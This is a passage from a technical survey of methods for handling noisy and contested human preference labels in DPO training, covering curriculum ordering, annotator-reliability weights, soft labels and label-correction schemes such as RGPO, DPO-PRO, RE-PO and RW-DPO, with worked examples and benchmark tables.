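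Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the difficulty of the prompt separately from the closeness of the two answers in a pair. For prompt difficulty, they sample ten answers from the starting model, compute the perplexity of each with another language model, and take the standard deviation. For closeness, they use the absolute difference between the two answers' GPT-4 scores. On UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.12. The prompt measure had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity.

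They divide each measure into thirds to form a nine-cell grid, then train on the cells one after another without dropping any pairs. Their best fixed order on UltraFeedback moves diagonally across the grid, so prompts get harder and answers get closer at about the same rate. A self-paced version chooses the next cell by how much the loss on each cell's held-out pairs fell during the previous stage. It found an order similar to the diagonal one.

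The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback are averages over five runs:

| Training order | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.2 | 28.6 |
| Stages with randomly assigned pairs | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| By prompt complexity | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| By closeness of answers | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| By both, best fixed order | 41.2 | 35.1 |
| By both, self-paced | 41.8 | 35.6 |

Random stages did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so the gains seem to come from the order itself. Human judges preferred the fixed diagonal order in 58% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and ordinary DPO in 27%. The largest improvements on MT-Bench were in mathematics, reasoning and coding, where a difficulty filter may remove useful examples.

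This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that sorting brings little benefit and that ending on hard pairs does harm. One reason may be that they compared sorted and shuffled versions of the easy pairs only, which vary less in difficulty, so their order matters less. The two methods also put different pairs last, because a high held-out loss marks pairs whose labels disagree with the model's predictions, while the grid doesn't take the label into account.

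The reference model may matter too. Li and colleagues replace it with the current model whenever the two differ too much. This resets p to 0.5 for every pair, as at the start of training. A pair that the model had contradicted with p = 0.10 would then have a DPO factor of 0.5 instead of 0.90. Late in training, this would weaken the updates from wrong labels, but also from correct ones like pair 3's.

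Resets could also help explain how the curriculum withstands label noise. With 20% of the labels reversed at random, ordinary DPO lost 0.47 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, while the best fixed order lost 0.30. Li and colleagues say the curriculum filters out noise, but their measures, like TUR-DPO's weights, don't depend on the label, so each stage should contain about the same share of wrong labels.

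### A curriculum without human labels

*An Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Self-Alignment Framework for Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) uses uncertainty to set both the preference labels and the training order. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and each answer gets three scores from 0 to 1. The first is 1 minus the average similarity among the five answers. The second is the probability, according to a separate inference model, that the prompt doesn't support the answer. The third is a safety classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe. The answer's total uncertainty is a weighted average of the three scores, with higher scores given more weight. The least uncertain answer becomes the preferred one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the rest.

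By this definition, all five answers to a prompt get the same similarity score, so the choice between them depends on the inference model and the safety classifier, not on the model's own uncertainty. The inference score may also penalise good answers, since a question rarely implies its own answer.

DPO then runs in three stages, first on pairs whose uncertainties differ by more than 0.7, then on pairs with gaps between 0.4 and 0.7, and finally on the rest. Under the paper's formula, a difference in one score alone can produce a gap of at most 0.58, so the rejected answers in the first stage must be much worse on both support and safety. This makes the pairs easy but limits what the model can learn from them.

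Sun and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B scored 5.9 out of 10 for harmlessness with one training stage, 6.4 with two, 7.0 with three and 6.8 with four. They did not test stages with randomly assigned pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of training in stages. In their main comparison, the three-stage method scored 7.9 on the same task with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 0.3 and 0.6. If the thresholds caused that difference, they matter almost as much as the choice between one stage and three.

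## Weights taken from annotators' votes

Pairs 1 and 4 have the same p but different votes, so any weight computed from p alone is the same for both. A developer who kept the individual votes can compute a weight from those instead. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

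### How RGPO turns votes into a weight

Some annotators are more careful than others, so RGPO first estimates how much each person's vote is worth. It assumes that every pair i has a true preference t, which is A, B or a tie. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table of the chances C_j(k | t) that j votes k when the truth is t. Nobody observes t, so RGPO uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the truth for each pair from the votes y_ij and the current tables:

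γ_i(t) = b(t) ∏_j C_j(y_ij | t) / Σ_t′ b(t′) ∏_j C_j(y_ij | t′),

where b(t) is the share of all pairs with truth t. The second step updates the tables from those estimates, using the pairs that annotator j judged:

C_j(k | t) = Σ_i γ_i(t) · [y_ij = k] / Σ_i γ_i(t).

The bracket is 1 if j voted k and 0 otherwise, and b(t) becomes the average of γ_i(t). Once the values converge, RGPO labels each pair with its most probable t and drops those labeled as ties. An annotator's reliability R_j is the average of C_j(A | A), C_j(tie | tie) and C_j(B | B).

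The weight comes from the reliability-weighted vote, leaving out anyone who called a tie:

P_A = Σ R_j over votes for A / Σ R_j over votes for A or B,

s = 1 − H(P_A),

weight = ½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1].

H is the entropy in bits, so the agreement s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. If all annotators are equally reliable, s is 1 for a 5–0 vote, 0.28 for 4–1 and 0.03 for 3–2. But s is never negative, so tanh(s/λ) isn't either, and the final weight cannot fall below one half. With λ = 1, the default, the three weights are 0.88, 0.64 and 0.51. (The appendix also mentions normalising the output to between 0 and 1. Stretching the weights over that range would remove the floor, but the printed formula doesn't do so.)

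RGPO uses reliability differently for the label and the weight, so a pair with a nearly certain label can get a low weight. Ignoring ties, suppose three annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A and two who are right 90% of the time choose B. The first step gives B a probability of 96%, but the reliabilities add up to 1.8 on each side, so s is 0 and the pair gets the lowest possible weight.

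### The rule on the five pairs

With equal reliabilities, and assuming that RGPO doesn't drop the 3–2 pairs as ties, the example pairs get these values:

| Pair | Votes | p | DPO push, 1 − p | Agreement s | RGPO weight | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 5–0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5–0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
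| 5 | 3–2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The weight separates pairs 1–3 from pairs 4 and 5. Pair 3, which most of the earlier rules weakened, reversed or removed, keeps its full weight because its vote was unanimous. The votes determine how far to trust the label, while DPO's factor 1 − p already accounts for how much the model still has to learn from it. The separation is mild because the weight has a floor. Pair 5's share of the total push falls only from 24% to 16%, whereas using s as the weight would reduce it to 1%.

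### Whether the weights help

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, and on HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO, SimPO and IPO (a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin), and compared each with the same method trained on unweighted majority labels. RGPO improved 32 of 36 results. The table gives the win rates for DPO, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2.

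| Model and dataset | AlpacaEval: untrained | DPO | With RGPO | Arena-Hard: untrained | DPO | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref | 30.3 | 35.6 | 38.3 | 36.9 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen, MultiPref | 49.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

On HelpSteer2, DPO made the models worse on three of the four measures, and RGPO mostly reversed the decline. The annotator reliabilities there are also doubtful, because HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on.

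RGPO changes both the labels and the weights, and an ablation with Llama on MultiPref separates their effects. The last two rows come from a comparison of ways to scale the weight.

| Labels | Weights | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Equal | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Majority | Agreement, tanh | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Inferred | Equal | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
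| Inferred | Agreement, tanh | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| Inferred | Agreement s, unscaled | 39.1 | 35.5 | – |
| Inferred | s, shifted to average 1 | 39.1 | 36.4 | – |

With inferred labels, the weights add 0.6 to 1.2 points. With majority labels, they lower two of the three scores, by 0.5 and 1.2 points, and raise the third by 0.2. These differences are smaller than the benchmarks' standard errors, and the paper lists a single random seed. Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels, partly because RGPO classifies 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties and drops them, while majority voting drops 12%.

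Giving almost no weight to pairs with split votes worked worse than weighting all pairs equally. With unscaled s, this might be because the average update was smaller, but the shifted version, which keeps the average weight at 1, also did worse than equal weights. The best length-adjusted score, 39.1, came with λ = 3, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66. RGPO is therefore good evidence for using several votes to clean labels, but weak evidence for weighting pairs by agreement.

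### Preference strength as a cheaper signal

Collecting four votes on every pair costs about four times as much as collecting one. A developer could instead ask one annotator how strong the preference is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tests whether such ratings predict agreement among annotators, using HelpSteer3, where annotators rate a preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). The researchers hid one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which the others, usually two people, agreed on which response was better. The hidden vote matched theirs in 96.4% of the 3,236 cases where their average strength rating was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases where it was higher.

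A perfect record on nearly 4,000 human votes is suspicious, and an earlier dataset from the same series suggests a possible cause. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) kept the three most similar votes on each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, and dropped the pair if these votes were more than two points apart. If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter, two positive votes could be joined by a negative one only if both were 1 and the third was −1. Two votes of 2, for example, would rule out a −1, which is three points away. All dissent would then fall in the weakest group, as the audit found, regardless of what people's strength ratings meant.

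The audit also overstates how much annotators agree, because it includes only cases where the remaining annotators agree with each other. A pair with a 3–0 vote supplies three matches, while a pair with a 2–1 vote supplies only one case, a mismatch. The paper notes that its rates depend on this condition and that the result doesn't establish strength as a calibrated measure of confidence.

Preference strength seems useful in training. Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by the strength, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Their 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for both the plain loss and a version that requires a larger reward gap on stronger preferences. When they started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7 with the weighted loss, 92.7 with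 the plain loss and 93.0 with the larger-gap version. However, each strength is an average over about three annotators, so a high value partly reflects agreement among them.

On some pairs in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A single annotator's strength rating can't show this disagreement, so the rule would triple the pair's weight when that annotator reported a strong preference.

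### Vote shares as targets

A weighted label still pushes p towards 1, only more slowly or quickly. A soft label changes the destination. If q is the share of votes for the first answer and p is the model's probability for it, the loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and the push on the margin is q − p. Training stops pushing when p equals the vote share. For the three unanimous pairs, q is 1 and the push is the same as in DPO. On pair 5 it is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, a ninth of DPO's. On pair 4 it is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, so the model learns to be less sure. No positive weight on the majority label can do this. If some annotators call a tie, Fang and colleagues count each tie as half a vote for both answers.

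Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, add caution about q itself. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the least favourable share q̂ near the estimate, meaning the one that gives the model the highest loss. The limit is

(q̂ − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the degree of caution. The solution is simple: q̂ lies √(ρq(1 − q)) away from q, on the side that contradicts the model, and stays between 0 and 1. As long as q̂ doesn't hit 0 or 1, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) × |M| to the soft-label loss, where M is the DPO margin. With ρ = 0.1, the penalty on a 3–2 vote is strong enough to hold the best margin at exactly zero, so the model learns no preference between the two answers. On a 4–1 vote, p settles at 0.67.

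The penalty disappears when q is 0 or 1, so a pair with a unanimous vote is trained with ordinary DPO. A single vote is therefore treated the same as five matching votes, although it provides very little evidence about q. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 0 with ε and 1 with 1 − ε, which makes the same adjustment to every such pair.

The DPO-PRO paper reports no test on human votes. In one experiment q came from a reward model, and in the other from ten verdicts by a language model. On UltraFeedback with 30% of the preference signal reversed, plain DPO did slightly better than DPO-PRO on all three measures. With 60% reversed, DPO-PRO did better on all three, but at that level the labels are wrong on average, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage. In the second experiment, on a public health task, DPO-PRO won 35% of comparisons without noise and 64% with noise, while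 DPO won 55% and 45%. Because DPO-PRO did better with noisier labels, it needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

With soft labels, as with ordinary DPO, the model's answers may also fail to reflect annotators' disagreement even when its p does. With β = 0.1, matching a 60–40 vote still requires the 58-fold change in the answers' relative probability calculated earlier.

### Disagreement as noise or as signal

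RGPO assumes each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but RGPO still measures annotators' reliability by their agreement with it. A consistent minority taste therefore lowers an annotator's influence on every pair. For example, an annotator might side with the consensus on 95% of ordinary pairs but like short answers where most people like long ones. If length decides 40% of the pairs and this annotator dissents on 95% of those, their reliability is about 0.59. Their vote then counts for 62% of a typical colleague's, even on a pair where one answer contains a factual error.

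Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that the problem starts with choosing a single winner. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means Malaysia with Sabah and Sarawak, but a majority label would keep only one of these answers. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged whether answers to locally relevant questions were acceptable, with three people rating three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority.

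That percentage is less striking than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers. Participants could also accept two answers and still prefer one. Their written reasons are better evidence. For a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, a majority accepted both an answer with practical advice and one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, whereas annotators forced to choose would have had to mark one as worse.

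But some disagreement is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often answer without a stable preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chat answers, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 17% of paired ratings of equivalent but differently worded prompts were more than 30 points apart. Treating such answers as minority values would preserve values that the annotators don't hold.

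The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

Their reliability test compares each annotator with themselves rather than with others. The annotator who likes short answers would pass it, while someone who clicks at random would fail. It can't detect people who consistently read "helpful" in different ways, but it is fairer to minorities than RGPO's measure. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) also avoids rewarding agreement. It weights each rater by their chance of being selected for a panel that represents the population.

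Supporters of soft labels reply that a developer needn't discard disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the distribution of their votes is the right target. *FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, applies the idea to DPO. Each vote becomes a range of values around 0.9 for "A is clearly better", 0.7 for "A is slightly better", 0.5 for a tie, 0.3 for "B is slightly better" and 0.1 for "B is clearly better". The method combines the votes into one number and uses it as the soft label.

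Pan and colleagues' formulas favour the majority, although they present the method as a way to preserve minority views. The formulas sort annotators by closeness to the consensus and give most of the weight to those in the middle of the order. With the paper's settings and five voters, a lone dissenter gets about 4% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. The table compares the methods, assuming equal reliabilities, ρ = 0.1 and "clearly better" votes on a single criterion. The last three columns give the value of p at which the gradient is zero.

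| Votes | RGPO weight (p still goes to 1) | Plain soft label | DPO-PRO | FGD-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4–1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3–2 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

FGD-Align hardly distinguishes a 4–1 vote from a unanimous one. It also gives less weight to criteria on which annotators disagree.

Even so, the trained model distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones fairly well. When Pan and colleagues used the closeness of p to 0.5 as a detector, Qwen2.5-7B trained on soft labels had an AUROC of 0.81 on MultiPref and 0.86 on HelpSteer2. DPO on majority labels gave 0.75 and 0.81, so the soft labels account for a gain of 0.05 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues found much lower values, 0.40 to 0.49, for ordinary reward models. The choice of test pairs probably explains much of that difference, since Pan and colleagues used only high-agreement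 and high-disagreement pairs, and Qwen already scored 0.73 and 0.79 before any preference training.

On prompts where annotators disagreed, the FGD-Align model also gave more varied answers than the DPO model, and slightly more varied answers than the untrained model. This is more direct evidence that soft targets can keep a model able to give several kinds of answer.

### How little a few votes reveal

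All these methods treat the split among three to five votes as the split in a whole population, but the margin of error with so few votes is very large. If every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the vote, then after a 3–2 vote the 95% range for the share of people who prefer the winner is 22% to 88%. The range is 40% to 99% after a 3–0 vote and 54% to almost 100% after a 5–0 vote. Measuring a 60–40 split to within ten points takes about 90 votes.

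Small samples of voters also make a population look more united than it is. A population split 60–40 has a true agreement score s of 0.03. With five random voters, s averages 0.20 because some samples come out 4–1 or 5–0 by chance. With three voters, it averages 0.34. RGPO would therefore give many contested pairs too much weight, and DPO-PRO would apply no caution to those whose sampled votes were unanimous.

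With so few votes, it may be better to train on them individually than to summarise them in a soft label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared soft labels with individual votes, where each pass through the data used a different vote for the same image. The two methods have the same average loss, but individual votes gave better results when each image had only a few votes. The methods tied when the full set of votes was used. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on preference pairs.

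The main drawback of collecting several votes per pair is that fewer pairs get labeled. MultiPref's annotators made about 42,000 judgments on 10,461 pairs, and with the same effort they could have labeled four times as many pairs once each. The larger set may be better for learning vote shares in general, as Li and colleagues found with simulated voters, but it can't show which individual pairs are contested or which annotators contradict themselves.

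Ghafouri and colleagues concede that full testing is expensive and suggest collecting repeated votes on a small subset of items, though they don't know how small it can be. Pooling the repeated votes from similar pairs makes them more informative. Five votes are too few to estimate how annotators split on one pair. But if 100 similar pairs, such as those that differ mainly in length, shared a 60–40 split, five votes on each would measure it with a standard error of about two percentage points. The developer could then set one weight or soft label for the whole group, including pairs that have only a single vote.

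## Using the model to decide which labels are wrong

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a developer can't check it against other votes. Some training methods check it against the model instead. If the model gives a label a low probability p, these methods treat that as evidence that the label is wrong, and either give the label less weight or reverse it. But a low p can also mean that the model is wrong, as it is on pair 3.

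### One error rate for every pair

The simplest corrections ignore the conflict. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. It puts a share 1 − ε of each pair's loss on the recorded label and a share ε on the opposite one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label's loss instead. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), uses

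[(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε).

If random errors reverse a share ε of the labels, this loss equals, on average, the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that both methods only shift DPO's factor 1 − p by a constant, to 1 − p − ε for cDPO and 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. With ε = 0.1, cDPO lowers the factor by 0.1 for every pair and rDPO raises it by 0.125, whether or not the model contradicts the label, so neither method identifies which labels are wrong. If pair 3's label were a mistake, rDPO would train the model on that mistake faster than DPO does. It relies on the more numerous correct labels, which get the same increase, to outweigh the wrong ones.

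This can work well when errors are random. In a test on writing positive film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. The researchers had removed pairs with similar rewards, so nearly every remaining pair had a clear right answer.

### RE-PO: the model against the annotator

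*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) estimates a separate chance of error for each label. It gives each annotator a reliability η, the chance that their label matches the true preference. It then alternates between two steps, as RGPO does, but uses the model's p instead of other people's votes.

The E-step uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability q that a label is correct:

q = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

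For pair 3, p is 0.10. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, q is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, because the model's nine-to-one odds against the label cancel the nine-to-one odds in its favour from the annotator's reliability. If the reliability is 0.7, q falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) = 0.21.

The M-step trains the model with q as a soft label, so the push towards the recorded answer is q − p. It also sets each annotator's reliability to the average q of their labels. The table shows the pushes on the five pairs, treating all the labels as if they came from the same annotator.

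| Pair | Votes | p | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | rDPO, ε = 0.1 | RE-PO, η = 0.9 | RE-PO, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 5–0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 5–0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

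RE-PO reverses labels only for annotators it estimates to be wrong more often than right. Its training procedure recomputes q from the current p at every step, so when η is above 0.5, q is always larger than p and the update still favours the recorded answer, however weakly. Cao and colleagues write that a q near 0 turns the update towards the other answer, but that doesn't follow from this procedure.

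The reliability update can lower an annotator's η because of the model's mistake. Suppose one person with η = 0.9 supplied all five labels. The average q is 0.86, which becomes the new η. If p stayed fixed and the two steps were repeated, η would settle at about 0.77 and pair 3's q at 0.27. In practice, the method moves η only a tenth of the way toward the new value with each batch. RGPO, which compares annotators with one another, would treat the same label as evidence that this person is reliable.

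At the start of training, p is 0.5 and q equals η, so the evidence against a label comes from what the model has learned from the other labels.

### Results for RE-PO

Cao and colleagues used RE-PO to train models on MultiPref, estimating a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. Compared with plain DPO, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different judge model. Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower. The annotators with low estimates may be careless, or they may have tastes the model hasn't learned.

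The largest gain came from data without annotator identities. On UltraFeedback prompts, with all labels assigned to one imaginary annotator, Mistral's length-controlled score rose from 28.5% to 35.5% when η started at 0.9. When η started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the score rose only to about 31%, less than half the gain.

RE-PO did less well in an outside comparison. Cho and colleagues tested it on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and it won 49.2% of comparisons with DPO on average. They tested it as a rival to their own method and did not train on MultiPref.

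Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as probably wrong do look wrong. In one pair, the prompt asked for a single number giving the topic of a text about a film. Both answers began with the right number, but the preferred one continued with a series of made-up problems, several with wrong solutions. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

### RW-DPO: a reliability for each pair

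Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates a reliability w for every pair instead of every annotator. The probability of the recorded label is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

When w = 1, this is ordinary DPO. When w = ½, the expression equals ½ for every p, so the model learns nothing from the pair. When w = 0, the method trains on the opposite label. Values between ½ and 1 give the label less weight, and values between 0 and ½ partly reverse it.

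If every pair had a free weight w, maximising the likelihood alone would set w to 0 wherever p is below 0.5, reversing every label that conflicts with the model's prediction. Luo and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on −log w. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises as w falls, so a label keeps its full weight unless p is far below 0.5. Below a chosen value of w the penalty stops rising, so it stays finite at w = 0 and a label can still be fully reversed.

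The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and retraining the model. To set the weights, it divides each margin by a measure of the spread of all margins. If that spread is 1, pair 3's margin stays at −2.2. With the settings used for language models, the other four pairs keep w = 1, while pair 3's weight falls to 0.64 and settles near 0.62 if the margins don't change. Because a weight of ½ already means "no information", this reduces the push on pair 3 from 0.90 to about 0.05. With one of the settings designed to recover reversed labels, w eventually reaches 0 and the push becomes −0.10, so the model learns to prefer the answer that all five annotators rejected.

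RW-DPO assumes that most labels are right. The likelihood can't establish this, because it stays the same when every label, every weight and every preference of the model is reversed. The penalty favours whichever solution reverses fewer labels, and starting from a model fitted with DPO steers the method towards the solution that treats most labels as right.

The recovery guarantee applies to a simplified model in which the margin is a linear function of a fixed number of features and each label is either right or fully reversed. The initial fit must point in nearly the right direction, and typical margins must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs. Then the share of reversed labels that the method misses and the share of correct labels that it flags both shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, even if a constant fraction of labels is wrong. The guarantee does not cover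 ties or partly reliable labels, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover their language-model settings either.

They tested those settings on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. The table gives win rates against DPO trained without the added errors, as scored by a reward model. PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, uses the margin to divide each pair's loss among the recorded label, the opposite label and a tie. cDPO and rDPO received the true error rate.

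| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

These results are good, but they are weak evidence that RW-DPO finds the wrong labels. It flagged only 30% to 31% of the reversed pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the other pairs, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were reversed. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than random corrections would have, yet its win rates were just as high. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had reversed no pairs. Much of the benefit probably comes from some effect of the changed loss other than finding wrong labels.

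### Other signals of a wrong label

*When Human Preferences Flip* (AAAI 2026) introduces flipping-aware DPO, which uses logistic regression to estimate the chance that a pair's label is reversed. The regression's inputs are the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the model, and the size of the margin. None of these features depends on which answer the label marks as preferred, so two pairs with equally long answers and equally large margins can get the same estimated error rate even if the model's ranking matches one label and contradicts the other.

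Once the method has this estimate, it treats the conflict in the same way as RE-PO and RW-DPO. If ρ is the estimated reliability of a label, all three give the pair a push of

(1 − p) × (2ρ − 1)p / [ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − p)].

RE-PO computes ρ from the annotator's record, while RW-DPO computes it from the pair itself. Flipping-aware DPO predicts an error rate from the features and sets ρ to 1 minus that rate.

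Features can help a lot when errors follow a simple pattern. The researchers used a logistic model to decide which labels to reverse, then gave flipping-aware DPO only length as a feature. Its estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true error probabilities. With 40% of the labels reversed in one dataset, a small Pythia model trained with flipping-aware DPO ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% after DPO. Without added errors, the method's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO, so tests with artificial errors may be a poor guide to its value on real labels.

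*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, July 2026) trains a small network to choose the weights. The network's inputs are the sum of the two answers' implicit rewards and the difference between them, which reflects any conflict with the label. To train the network, the researchers reword each prompt by translating it into Chinese and back. They then adjust the network so that the weighted training makes the model's preferences more consistent between the original and reworded prompts.

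On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels reversed, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for reversed ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% reversed, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely differed between the two groups. The researchers also tried using p itself as the weight instead of the network's output. Measured by wins minus losses against DPO, this did about as well as the network in two of six tests and worse in the other four.

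Checking whether the model's preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded by translation can expose a preference that depends on how the prompt happens to be phrased. This is only a partial check, because the two answers don't change, so a model that always favours the longer answer will pass.

### Wrong label or wrong model

If a pair has a right answer and the model disagrees with the label, one of them is wrong. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, the model is right on 90% of pairs, and the two make mistakes independently. They will conflict on 26% of pairs, with the label wrong on 18% and the model wrong on 8%. Reversing every label the model contradicts would then correct more than twice as many labels as it spoiled. If the model is right on only 70% of pairs, the conflicts consist of 14% of pairs where the label is wrong and 24% where the model is wrong, so reversal would spoil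 more labels than it corrected. Reversal helps only if the model is more accurate than the labels. That may explain why Gao and colleagues gained less than one point when they reversed the labels that a reward model contradicted.

The model's judgments need to be independent of the annotators' errors as much as they need to be accurate. If the model has learned a bias from the labels, such as hurried annotators' habit of choosing the longer answer, its predictions will match the wrong labels and conflict with the careful ones. A method that gives less weight to conflicting labels then discounts the ones most needed to correct the bias. Luo and colleagues point out that even a minority of wrong labels can mislead the model in this way if the errors depend on the features of the pair. The errors bias the initial DPO fit, and RW-DPO stays near that fit.

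In their simulations, how much RW-DPO helped depended on which labels were wrong. When they reversed only labels on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the reversals, and 91% of its flags were right. The error in the direction of the learned preference was 0.092, compared with 0.150 for DPO and 0.078 with correct labels. When the mislabeling depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, RW-DPO reduced this error only slightly, to 0.566 from DPO's 0.591, compared with 0.153 with correct labels.

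Contested pairs create a further problem, because a split in the labels can come from differing tastes or from mistakes. Take many similar pairs with one label each, and let P be the share of labels that favour answer A. If every label has reliability ρ and the true chance of preferring A is p, then

2P − 1 = (2ρ − 1)(2p − 1).

We can learn only the product on the right from the labels. Suppose P is 0.6. If the labels are perfectly reliable, people are split 60 to 40. If reliability is 0.9, the true split is 62.5 to 37.5, and if it is 0.7, the true split is 75 to 25. If it is 0.6, everyone prefers A and every label favoring B is a mistake. A method that underestimates reliability therefore trains the model to overestimate how much people agree. This applies to rDPO and the three methods that share a formula. cDPO instead underestimates agreement, settling at 0.58 if ε is 0.1.

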